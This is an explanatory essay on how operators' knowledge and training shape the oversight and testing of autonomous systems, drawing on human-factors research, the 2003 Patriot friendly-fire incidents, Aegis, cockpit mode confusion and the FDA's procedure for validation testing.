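# How operators' understanding and training affect the testing and oversight of autonomous systems

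## What people do when a machine acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction. Aircraft autopilots, air-defence batteries, driver-assistance systems and software agents that write and run code are all autonomous to some degree. Few of them run without people. People set the goal, watch the system and take over when things go wrong. Before it enters service, other people test it and decide whether the results are good enough. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, began studying such arrangements decades ago. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) listed chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients. What all these people know, and how they trained, affects the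 harm a system does in service and, less obviously, what a test of the system shows.

### Operators, test participants and evaluators

The *operator* supervises or uses the system in service. In a test, someone else usually takes the operator's place. This is either a *test participant*, who plays the operator's part so that others can study the result, or a *safety operator*, who watches the system during live trials and takes over to prevent harm. The *evaluator* designs, runs, scores or interprets the test. For a car that steers itself on motorways, the operator is the owner commuting to work, the test participant is a volunteer in a driving simulator, and the safety operator is an employee behind the wheel of a prototype on a public road. The evaluator is the engineer who chose the hazards the volunteer would meet and set the latest point at which a takeover (the operator taking direct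 control) would count as a success.

The operator's knowledge directly affects the risk of harm. A test participant's knowledge stands in for the operator's, so test results apply in service only to the extent that the two people resemble each other. US law reflects this by defining operational testing as a way to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable in combat for "typical military users". *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a January 2021 workshop held by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, quotes this definition. Safety operators complicate testing in a different way. Their job is to stop failures from hurting anyone, so if they do it well, the trial record contains fewer bad outcomes than the machine would have produced by itself.

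The evaluator's knowledge limits what a test can find. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, uses the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between the system, the engineer's model of the system, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. An evaluator studying what operators understand therefore relies on her own model of their models, and can measure only what she thinks to ask about.

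Participants in the ARLIS workshop wanted testers to treat the human as part of the system being tested, because measuring only a machine's speed and precision misses much of what decides whether a mission succeeds. In this approach, called *human-in-the-loop evaluation*, people work with the system during the test, and testers measure how the people and the machine perform together.

### Approving, watching, or neither

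*Supervisory control* means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, according to *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a US National Research Council workshop. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The workshop record's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button as the automatic doors close. In a harder case, a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards when conditions become extreme, but people must take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely themselves.

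Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle of five activities common to all supervisory jobs. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better next time. In a later statement for HFES, the professional society for human factors, Sheridan made diagnosis a separate activity between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since an operator can see that something is wrong without knowing what. The supervisor sees the process only through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that she may not know whether the machine is adjusting to new readings from the outside world or just carrying out her last command.

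Systems vary in how much control they give the operator, and the difference matters most when the operator does nothing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent more than 35 years working with Army air-defence systems, including the Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that Patriot in its semi-automatic mode does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. This is *in-the-loop* control, in which a person makes all or most of the decisions. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley calls this *on-the-loop*, or supervisory, control. He reserves "autonomy" for systems that nobody can guide or stop at all.

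If an operator looks away for ten seconds, a system that needs her approval waits, while one that acts unless she vetoes it goes ahead. Neither default is safe in itself. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, so a battery that waits for approval may let a missile through. Requiring approval also loses most of its protective value if the operator approves whatever the screen proposes.

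Official labels are a poor guide to which arrangement is in force. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Hawley's usage would exclude such a weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. An evaluator would do better to ask what the machine does if the person does nothing, and how long the person has to intervene.

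Even when operators can stop a machine, they may have no real control over it. In Hawley's experience, developers and users thought that meeting the requirement for "positive human control" took little more than having somebody sit at the console. He writes that with an inadequately trained crew, the Army had a "de facto fully automated system".

### Beliefs, attention and trust

Five terms describe what can go right or wrong in the operator's head, and researchers do not use all of them consistently.

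A *mental model* is what a person believes about how a system works, what it can do and how it fails. People use it to explain what they see and predict what will happen next. It can be useful without being accurate. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* repeats Norman's example of people who press the clear button on a calculator many more times than they need to. Their sums come out right, so they have no reason to find out how the button works. An operator can supervise a machine for years with a similarly flawed model, until the machine does something the model doesn't cover.

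*Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening now, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A driver sees brake lights three cars ahead, realises that the traffic is stopping, and expects the car in front to brake. Mica Endsley, who proposed the concept, divided it into levels, each dependent on the one below. A driver who misses the brake lights has nothing to interpret, and one who sees them but has a poor mental model of motorway traffic may interpret them wrongly.

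*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. A driver who follows the satnav on a familiar motorway, but reads the road signs where there are new roadworks, has roughly calibrated trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibration as a state with neither misuse nor disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain that misuse is relying on automation where one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that could do the job. They also observe that trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. Most modern systems are this complex, so training can improve an operator's trust but is unlikely to replace it with full understanding. Sheridan and Hennessy had already noted that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy they perceive the machine to be, whatever its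 real reliability.

*Automation bias* is over-reliance on a system's output, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. For example, a writer accepts a spelling checker's wrong correction, or sends a letter with "form" where she meant "from" because the checker did not underline it. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, as when someone stops reading bank statements because the automatic payments have been correct for years. Complacency can last a long time before anything goes wrong, whereas automation bias shows only when the output is wrong or incomplete. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention, so laziness need not be the cause.

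Other authors distinguish complacency from automation bias differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of an automated system after a long run of correct performance. They attribute operators' errors to automation bias when the system gives wrong advice and to complacency when it gives none. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which definitions the experimenters used.

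### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the later work on supervision starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. Broadly, the operator must watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

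Taking over from a machine requires manual skills that monitoring does not maintain. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the output starts to swing after she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own control of it. Yet operators usually take over because something is already wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than average.

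Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom theory does not last without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm to act at once has no time to do so.

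Monitoring a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring a computer's decisions is an "impossible task". The computer is used because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person can, so the operator cannot check them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why it should be adequate for judging them.

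She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice during ordinary work.

Bainbridge assembled this argument from other people's studies and ran no experiment to test it as a whole. She also limits its scope, noting that the takeover problem mostly disappears where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, because the plant can shut itself down. She reports a study in which an autopilot freed pilots to plan ahead during aircraft emergencies, although the same pilots planned less deeply when the trouble lay in the environment outside. Her account has held up well in at least one demanding case. More than thirty years later, Hawley found fading skills, failing vigilance and over-trust among Patriot crews. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends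 the argument to training and written procedures, which organisations use to make human performance less variable, but which work only because people can vary what they do.

### Why the operator is in every test result

A machine error leads to harm unless someone notices it and then does the right thing in time. In the simplest form:

chance of harm = chance of machine error × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of the right response in time)

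The last term is the chance that an operator who has noticed an error responds well. Suppose a machine makes one error in 1,000 tasks. If one group of operators has a 0.9 chance of noticing an error and a 0.8 chance of then responding well, they catch 72% of errors (0.9 × 0.8), leaving 0.28 harms per 1,000 tasks. A second group using the same machine, with chances of 0.5 and 0.6, catches 30%, leaving 0.70 harms per 1,000 tasks, 2.5 times as many.

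These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem for testing. If people like the first group take part in the test and people like the second run the system in service, the test understates the harm by a factor of 2.5, even if every count in it is correct. Testing the machine alone gives only the rate of one error per 1,000, which isn't enough to predict the harm under either group. To get the second group down to 0.28 harms through better engineering alone, the manufacturer would have to cut machine errors from 1 to 0.4 per 1,000. It also helps to measure the chance that operators notice an error separately from the chance that they then respond correctly. If the second group learned to notice every error but responded no better, 0.40 harms would remain.

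The expression is a simplification. It gives the same weight to a scraped bumper and a fatal collision, and it leaves out harm that begins with the operator, who may give a reliable machine the wrong instructions. Its terms may also depend on each other. Fog that confuses a car's sensors also hides the car's mistake from the driver, so the errors that machines make most may be the ones that people notice least. If Bainbridge is right, the terms also change together over time. For example, if an upgrade halved the machine's errors to 0.5 per 1,000, and the first group, with less to do, slowly declined to the level of the second, harm would rise from 0.28 to 0.35 per 1,000.

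The largest omission is needless intervention. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators can step in too often or too forcefully because they distrust the system, do not understand what it would do without them, or like to be involved. If the machine makes one error in 1,000 tasks, it works correctly in the other 999. If an operator interrupts 1% of those 999 tasks, and one interruption in 20 does harm, that adds about 0.5 harms per 1,000 tasks, more than the 0.28 that the better group failed to prevent. This operator would still score well on a test that counts only missed errors.

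## Working out what the operator has to know

Whether an operator notices an error and responds well depends partly on what she knows. Before anyone can teach or test that knowledge, somebody has to write it down. A full description of the machine makes a long list, and it still omits things she needs, such as whether she may switch the system off without asking. Starting from the decisions that the machine leaves to her gives a shorter and more useful list. For the car that steers itself on motorways, the procedure goes like this:

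1. List the decisions left to the operator, including the decision to do nothing. The driver decides when to switch the steering on, whether to leave it on, and when to take the wheel.
2. For each decision, list the information it depends on and where the operator gets it. To decide whether to leave the steering on, the driver needs to know whether the lane markings continue.
3. List the system's modes, how the operator can tell which one is active, and what the same action does in each. Touching the brake might switch off the speed control but leave the steering on.
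4. List the signs that the system is failing, including failures that set off no alarm.
5. Work out the time available, from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which acting still helps.
6. Write down who has the authority to act, and who must ask permission.
7. Turn each entry into a question with a right answer or a situation with a right action. Nobody can test whether a driver "understands lane keeping". An evaluator can test whether she knows that the car stops steering, without a chime, when the markings disappear.

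Step 5 can show that the arrangement is unworkable. If the driver has four seconds to respond and a well-trained person needs six, more knowledge will not help, and the designers have to change the car.

### Finding the entries

Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into levels, also developed *goal-directed task analysis*, which mainly covers steps 1 and 2. The analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, not their equipment. She breaks each goal into smaller goals and then into decisions phrased as questions. For each decision, she lists what the operator must notice, understand and foresee. An air-defence crew's goal might be to protect troops without hitting friendly aircraft, and one decision would be "Is this track hostile?" (A track is an object the radar is following.) The crew must notice the track's speed, height and heading, understand whether these fit a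 friendly aircraft going home, and foresee where the track will be in half a minute. Because the analyst ignores the existing displays, she can discover that operators need something no display shows. But she can miss the modes, since an expert talking about goals may never mention that one command has two different effects.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is better at finding such commands. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed this hazard analysis method. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who commands what and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it or withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they ask why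 the controller might make each mistake.

In STPA, every controller, human or computer, acts on a model of the process it controls. For a person, this is the mental model. Analysts therefore include an operator's false beliefs among the possible causes of an accident, just as they include a broken sensor, and evaluators can test for each belief. STPA does not show how common a false belief is, and analysts can overlook a control loop.

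Interviews about real events can fill some of the gaps. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones. Each pilot described one time they stepped in unprompted during automated flight and one time the system alerted them to step in. The interviewers chose from 95 prepared prompts about the pilots' expectations, actions and surroundings, with extra questions about trust. Pilots talked most about what the displays showed, the state of the aircraft, technical conditions and monitoring the system. In three of the nine unprompted cases, the aircraft had a fault that the system had not yet reported, so a list based only on alarms would have missed all three.

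The interviews are a limited source for such a list. Grindley and colleagues asked only about events that had not ended badly, so their pilots had known enough to cope. How often pilots mention something is also a weak guide to how much it matters.

### The Tornado

The Patriot crews of 2003 show what happens when entries are missing. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system the United States built for nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley explains that Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies, including his own, suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use that mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust and rely on the automatic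 mode.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both of its crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, the battery's operators saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

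The crew needed to know at least three things to judge that symbol. First, the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could meet them. Second, the lack of an IFF reply could mean a faulty transponder, which the British board of inquiry thought the Tornado had, or missing codes. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. Third, waiting would have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

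A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the breadth of the criteria matters. Suppose that for every real anti-radiation missile, 500 friendly aircraft fly past the battery, and that the computer labels 99% of the missiles and 0.5% of the aircraft as missiles. It would produce about 2.5 false labels for each correct one, so a track labeled as a missile would be a real missile only 28% of the time. A crew that knows only that the computer catches 99% of missiles cannot tell that most of its missile labels are false.

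The board found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about spotting false alarms. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If they were right, an evaluator who scored the crew on following procedure would have passed them.

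### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before the system fired. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode without being able to shoot. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

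The procedure, applied to that one order, gives the following list.

| Step | Entry for the order to bring launchers to ready |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to move launchers from standby to ready |
| Information | Whether the missile track is real; which friendly aircraft are nearby |
| Modes | In automatic mode a ready launcher fires at the track; in semi-automatic mode it waits for approval |
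| Signs of failure | Radar interference can create a track where there is no missile |
| Time | Seconds, though an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight |
| Authority | The director may order readiness, which in automatic mode amounts to an order to fire |
| Test question | "The battery is in automatic mode and holds a missile track. What happens if you order launchers to ready?" |

Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the entry on modes or did not remember it under pressure. An evaluator could have found out which by first asking him the test question in a quiet room, and later putting him in a simulator, with the launchers on standby and a false track on the screen, to see what he ordered. If he had got the question wrong, he would have needed teaching. If he had answered correctly but still given the order in the simulator, he knew the rule but lost track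 of the mode, and a clearer display or a change to the controls would probably have helped more than another lesson.

The Army eventually changed the controls. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic firing, as standby did, but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. With Weapon Safe on, a director who forgets what "ready" does can no longer start an engagement by accident.

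When the Hornet was lost, standby was an improvised practice less than two weeks old, so even a careful analysis from before the war would not have covered it. Analysts need to go through the list again whenever crews change how they use a system, even if the machine stays the same.

The "signs of failure" entry is less certain because accounts of the track differ. Hawley's 2017 paper attributes it to radar interference, but in 2011 he wrote that the system had misclassified the Hornet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. If interference can produce the same false track at two batteries, crews also need to know that agreement between batteries is weak confirmation.

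### Blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it judged that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged them to trust the system without question. The Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991.

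Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". This gives the board some support, although a crew can break a written rule while doing exactly what its unit has practised. In the same article, White's father said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son began trying to evade them. If so, the director had very little time to recognise the mistake and abort.

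Besides blaming the director, the board criticised Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and developers and users for their "blind faith in technology". Hawley told the officer who led the inquiry that human-factors research supported its findings. Hawley and the board disagree mostly about how much the director could have been expected to do, and Hawley has the better case. Aborting the missile would have corrected the director's error, but he made that error because he lacked a piece of knowledge that the Army could have identified in advance.

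The Army had been warned. Hawley described the risks of automatic operation in a 1992 working paper, and he writes that operational tests before the war produced some of the same kinds of incident. Similar incidents occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the test script. Hawley wants longer training built around hard cases, and is scathing about how little of it the Army adopted.

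### The Navy's Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with Aegis, a similar air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both systems have modes in which they identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or engage targets by themselves unless a person stops them.

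The services use these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, reversing the original advice. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. The crew that attacked the Tornado lacked this kind of guidance. In the same manual, however, the Navy told sailors to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

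The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against the automation. They conclude that an organisation's rules and training can bias operators in either direction, and that both carry risks. That seems right, but comparing two services and a handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. Ships and land batteries differ in their crews, surroundings and threats.

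In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an air-defence plan that had not reached every unit, a data link that failed for about three hours, and strike aircraft that commanders reassigned to air defence mid-mission, to the surprise of the ship's captain. Operators needed to know which friendly aircraft were in the air and what they were doing, and an operator could understand Aegis perfectly without knowing this.

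### Pilots and modes

The tactical director may have experienced *mode confusion*, which means acting on a wrong belief about which operating mode the system is in. Or he may have known the mode but not what "ready" did in it, which is a gap in his mental model. Much of the research on both problems comes from airline cockpits, where the flight computers have many modes and can switch between them without a direct command.

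In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied experienced airline pilots in simulated flights designed around moments when the automation would surprise anyone who did not fully understand it. They observed the pilots and questioned them about the system. The pilots generally managed routine tasks, but many had trouble keeping track of the active mode or predicting what the automation would do in less common situations. Ordinary flying rarely exposed these gaps, so a good service record did not show that a pilot's knowledge was complete. Other gaps arise because nobody has told pilots about a function, as happened with new software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

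Drivers have the same trouble with automated cars. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, reviews a simulator study in which drivers confused two driving modes mainly when the car was changing between them. She also reviews a survey in which drivers could tell driver assistance from full automation but struggled with the levels in between, and cites findings that drivers make little use of car manuals because the information is too technical and abstract. Since the confusion in the simulator arose mainly during mode changes, analysts should list those changes in step 3 as well as the modes themselves.

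### When nobody can write the list

Engineers can in principle read the program of Patriot or a flight computer and work out what the machine will do in each mode. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, so it has no such rules to read. Its developers can measure how often it fails but may be unable to describe when it will fail. The operator needs to know the system's *error boundary*, the term *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) uses for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

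Operators gain a great deal from knowing when a system will fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports on a study with a combat game in which the experimenters planted failures in the AI. One version stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out knew when to switch the AI off, or could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. But the experimenters wrote that rule, and the failures of a real learned system may not fit in a sentence as it does.

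An update can also move the boundary between the cases a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents the user's mental model as a function *m* that assigns each input *x* the value true if the user trusts the system to handle it and false otherwise. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, all on blurred images, and its operator has learned to check every blurred image and corrects all the errors. An update then halves the errors to 50, but they now fall on sharp images, which she does not check. The number of uncorrected errors rises from none to 50, and her experience will lead her to check the wrong images until she learns the new pattern.

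People are not especially good at learning such patterns. In experiments for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. That is reasonable to expect of people, since someone who can do hard sums can usually do easy ones, but AI systems sometimes fail at what people find easy and succeed at what they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this. They gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder tasks. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use, not understanding,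 so it doesn't show whether participants noticed which tasks the errors were on. It does suggest that evaluators cannot count on errors on easy tasks to make operators more careful than errors on hard tasks would.

Some kinds of error are also harder to see. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) followed people as they learned where a translation system went wrong. People with fluent or intermediate knowledge of the source language improved steadily with use, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. Incomplete output and garbled sounds were the easiest cues to notice, and errors about the topic were the hardest to detect. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, a study of drone collision warnings, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out that even for simple alarms, it is still unclear whether operators miss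 an error because it is inconspicuous or because they trust the system too much. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of error.

For a learned system, analysts have to use trials of a particular version to list the signs of failure, record the version, and repeat the trials after each update. The list will be incomplete, so the operator also needs a way to check an output without knowing in advance where the system fails. The translation experiment included two aids of this general kind. A transcript of the speech as the system recognized it helped people build accurate mental models, but highlighting suspected errors encouraged them to over-rely on the system.

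## Choosing and preparing the people who take part in a test

After analysts list what the operator has to know, an evaluator needs people to act as operators in the test. If these people know more than the operators in service, the evaluator may choose the wrong machine.

Suppose a manufacturer has two versions of a supervised system and stages 100 hazards to see how many the person and the machine catch between them. Experts test version A and catch 95. Newly trained staff test version B and catch 85, so version A looks better. The manufacturer then has both groups use both versions.

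| Hazards caught out of 100 (invented numbers) | Experts | Newly trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95 | 70 |
| Version B | 96 | 85 |

Both experts and newly trained staff do better with version B. The first comparison was misleading because experts used version A and newly trained staff used version B. When both groups use version A, newly trained staff catch 25 fewer hazards than experts. Version B reduces that gap by 15, so the newly trained staff using it still caught 10 fewer hazards than the experts using version A, which made version A look better.

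If four in five operators in service are newly trained, version A catches 75 hazards out of 100 (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70) and version B about 87. Choosing A would nearly double the number missed, from 13 to 25. Testing both versions with experts alone would have put B ahead by only 96 to 95, and the manufacturer might then have bought the cheaper one.

Running all four combinations takes more time and people. If the same people use both versions, half of each group should start with A and half with B, because practice on one version can help or hinder them on the other.

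### Who takes part

Developers are the easiest participants to find, and they can uncover crashes and check that a staged hazard works as planned. But a developer who put an ambiguous light on the display already knows what it means, so testing her cannot show whether anyone else would understand it. She may also want the system to pass. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, tells manufacturers not to use their own employees in final tests, except in the rare case where every real user is an employee. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, also rules out "key opinion leaders", prominent specialists whose views influence their colleagues, because they are rarely typical users.

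Expert testers, such as test pilots, can explore a system's limits safely and describe precisely what is wrong with it. If an expert cannot handle a malfunction, most ordinary operators probably can't either. Her failure is therefore strong evidence against a design, but her success is much weaker evidence for it.

Experience in a related job can also change how people see a system. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, surveyed 38 drone operators. Those who had flown crewed aircraft for at least 100 hours rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy than the others did, although the two groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general. The survey recorded opinions, so it does not show that operators with this experience intervene more often. Still, if a drone service plans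 to recruit people who have never flown crewed aircraft, a test with experienced pilots could miss problems caused by too much trust.

Tests with typical operators best predict what will happen in service. These operators are harder to recruit than developers, and they cannot always explain their mistakes. A new kind of system has no typical operators yet, so the evaluator has to guess who they will be. She also needs the full range of operators, including weaker ones, because an average operator may cope with a display that a tired or inexperienced colleague cannot.

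Tests with new users show what happens in the first days, when confusing features do the most damage, but they cannot show the complacency or fading skills that develop over months of uneventful supervision. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator study in which the automated car began following the vehicle ahead too closely. The 50 participants with usable data were volunteers aged 19 to 39 who had only a short training session with the simulated car. This group suits a study of how trust changes when automation fails, but is a poor basis for predicting how a 65-year-old would react, or an owner whose car has driven itself without incident for two years. The paper notes that drivers of automated cars range from trained safety drivers to inexperienced everyday users, and that the inexperienced are more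 likely to misjudge the system.

Different participants suit different stages of development. Developers and experts can find many faults while the design is still easy to change, but evaluators should not use their results to predict how the eventual operators will perform. The FDA warns that participants in early evaluations may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful".

### How much training to give them

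An evaluator can give participants the training planned for service, give them more than that, or vary it on purpose.

Training test participants to the standard planned for operators in service gives the best forecast of performance in service, provided that operators receive the planned training. A later cut, like the one to Patriot crews' training, can make the forecast too optimistic. Training all participants to the same standard also leaves the cause of a poor result unclear. If they miss a third of the hazards, the evaluator cannot tell whether a longer course would have helped.

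Testing people who have had extra training shows roughly the best that operators can do with a design. If thoroughly trained participants still miss an alarm, more training is unlikely to help, and the designers should change the alarm. But if they catch it, the evaluator has learned little about how operators with less training would do. Zacharias (2021), then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended emphasising training and teamwork before tests in a briefing titled *Human-Autonomy Teaming*. That is good advice if the armed forces will pay for the same preparation in service, but otherwise the extra preparation makes the system look better than it is.

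Evaluators can also give extra training without meaning to. Before the driving test, Correa-Jullian and colleagues explained the levels of driving automation to their participants and had them practise braking when a warning appeared on the screen. Car buyers may get no such practice, so the participants may have reacted better to the same warning a little later than a buyer would.

An evaluator can measure how much training matters by varying it. The evaluator recruits everyone from the same pool and assigns them at random to, say, a two-hour or a two-day course, because keener people might otherwise choose the longer one. If both groups miss the same alarm, the alarm probably needs redesigning. If only the two-hour group misses it, the buyer can compare the cost of longer courses with the cost of a better alarm.

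This takes more participants, which is a problem when qualified operators are scarce. A compromise that needs fewer participants would be to test the planned training alongside the version that would remain after a budget cut. The manufacturer would then know in advance how much safety depends on a course that someone may later shorten.

### The FDA's procedure for medical devices

The FDA's guidance on human factors, first finalised in 2016, includes a detailed procedure for *validation testing*, the final check that a device's intended users can operate it without serious errors.

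The manufacturer starts by dividing the users into groups. The FDA treats groups as distinct if they perform different tasks with the device, or if they differ in ways that would probably affect how they use it, such as age or professional training. Nurses and patients who use the same pump count as two groups. The participants should also reflect the variety within each group. Diabetes can damage eyesight and nerves, for example, so a test of a glucose meter should include people with these problems.

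Each group needs at least 15 participants. Participants testing devices sold in the United States should normally live there, because clinical practice, language and units of measurement differ between countries.

Participants receive the training real users would get, with the same content and format as far as practical. If most users would get little or no training, the participants get none. The FDA considers a test invalid if the participants' training differs from what users would receive.

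Because people forget, the test should not come straight after training. An hour's lunch break is sometimes long enough, but the FDA suggests a gap of one or more days where forgetting could create a risk. Participants testing a home device may be allowed to take the instructions away and review them, as real users could. The number of attempts should also match real use. Someone using an over-the-counter defibrillator in an emergency has no chance to practise first, so each participant in a test of that device gets only one session.

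During the test, participants work as independently as possible. The evaluator may not coach them, ask them to think aloud or tell them to read the instructions, though the instructions are available if real users would have them. Afterwards, the evaluator interviews them about errors and near misses to find out which part of the device caused them. If a serious error occurs and the manufacturer proposes more training as the remedy, it has to provide data showing that the training would reduce the risk enough.

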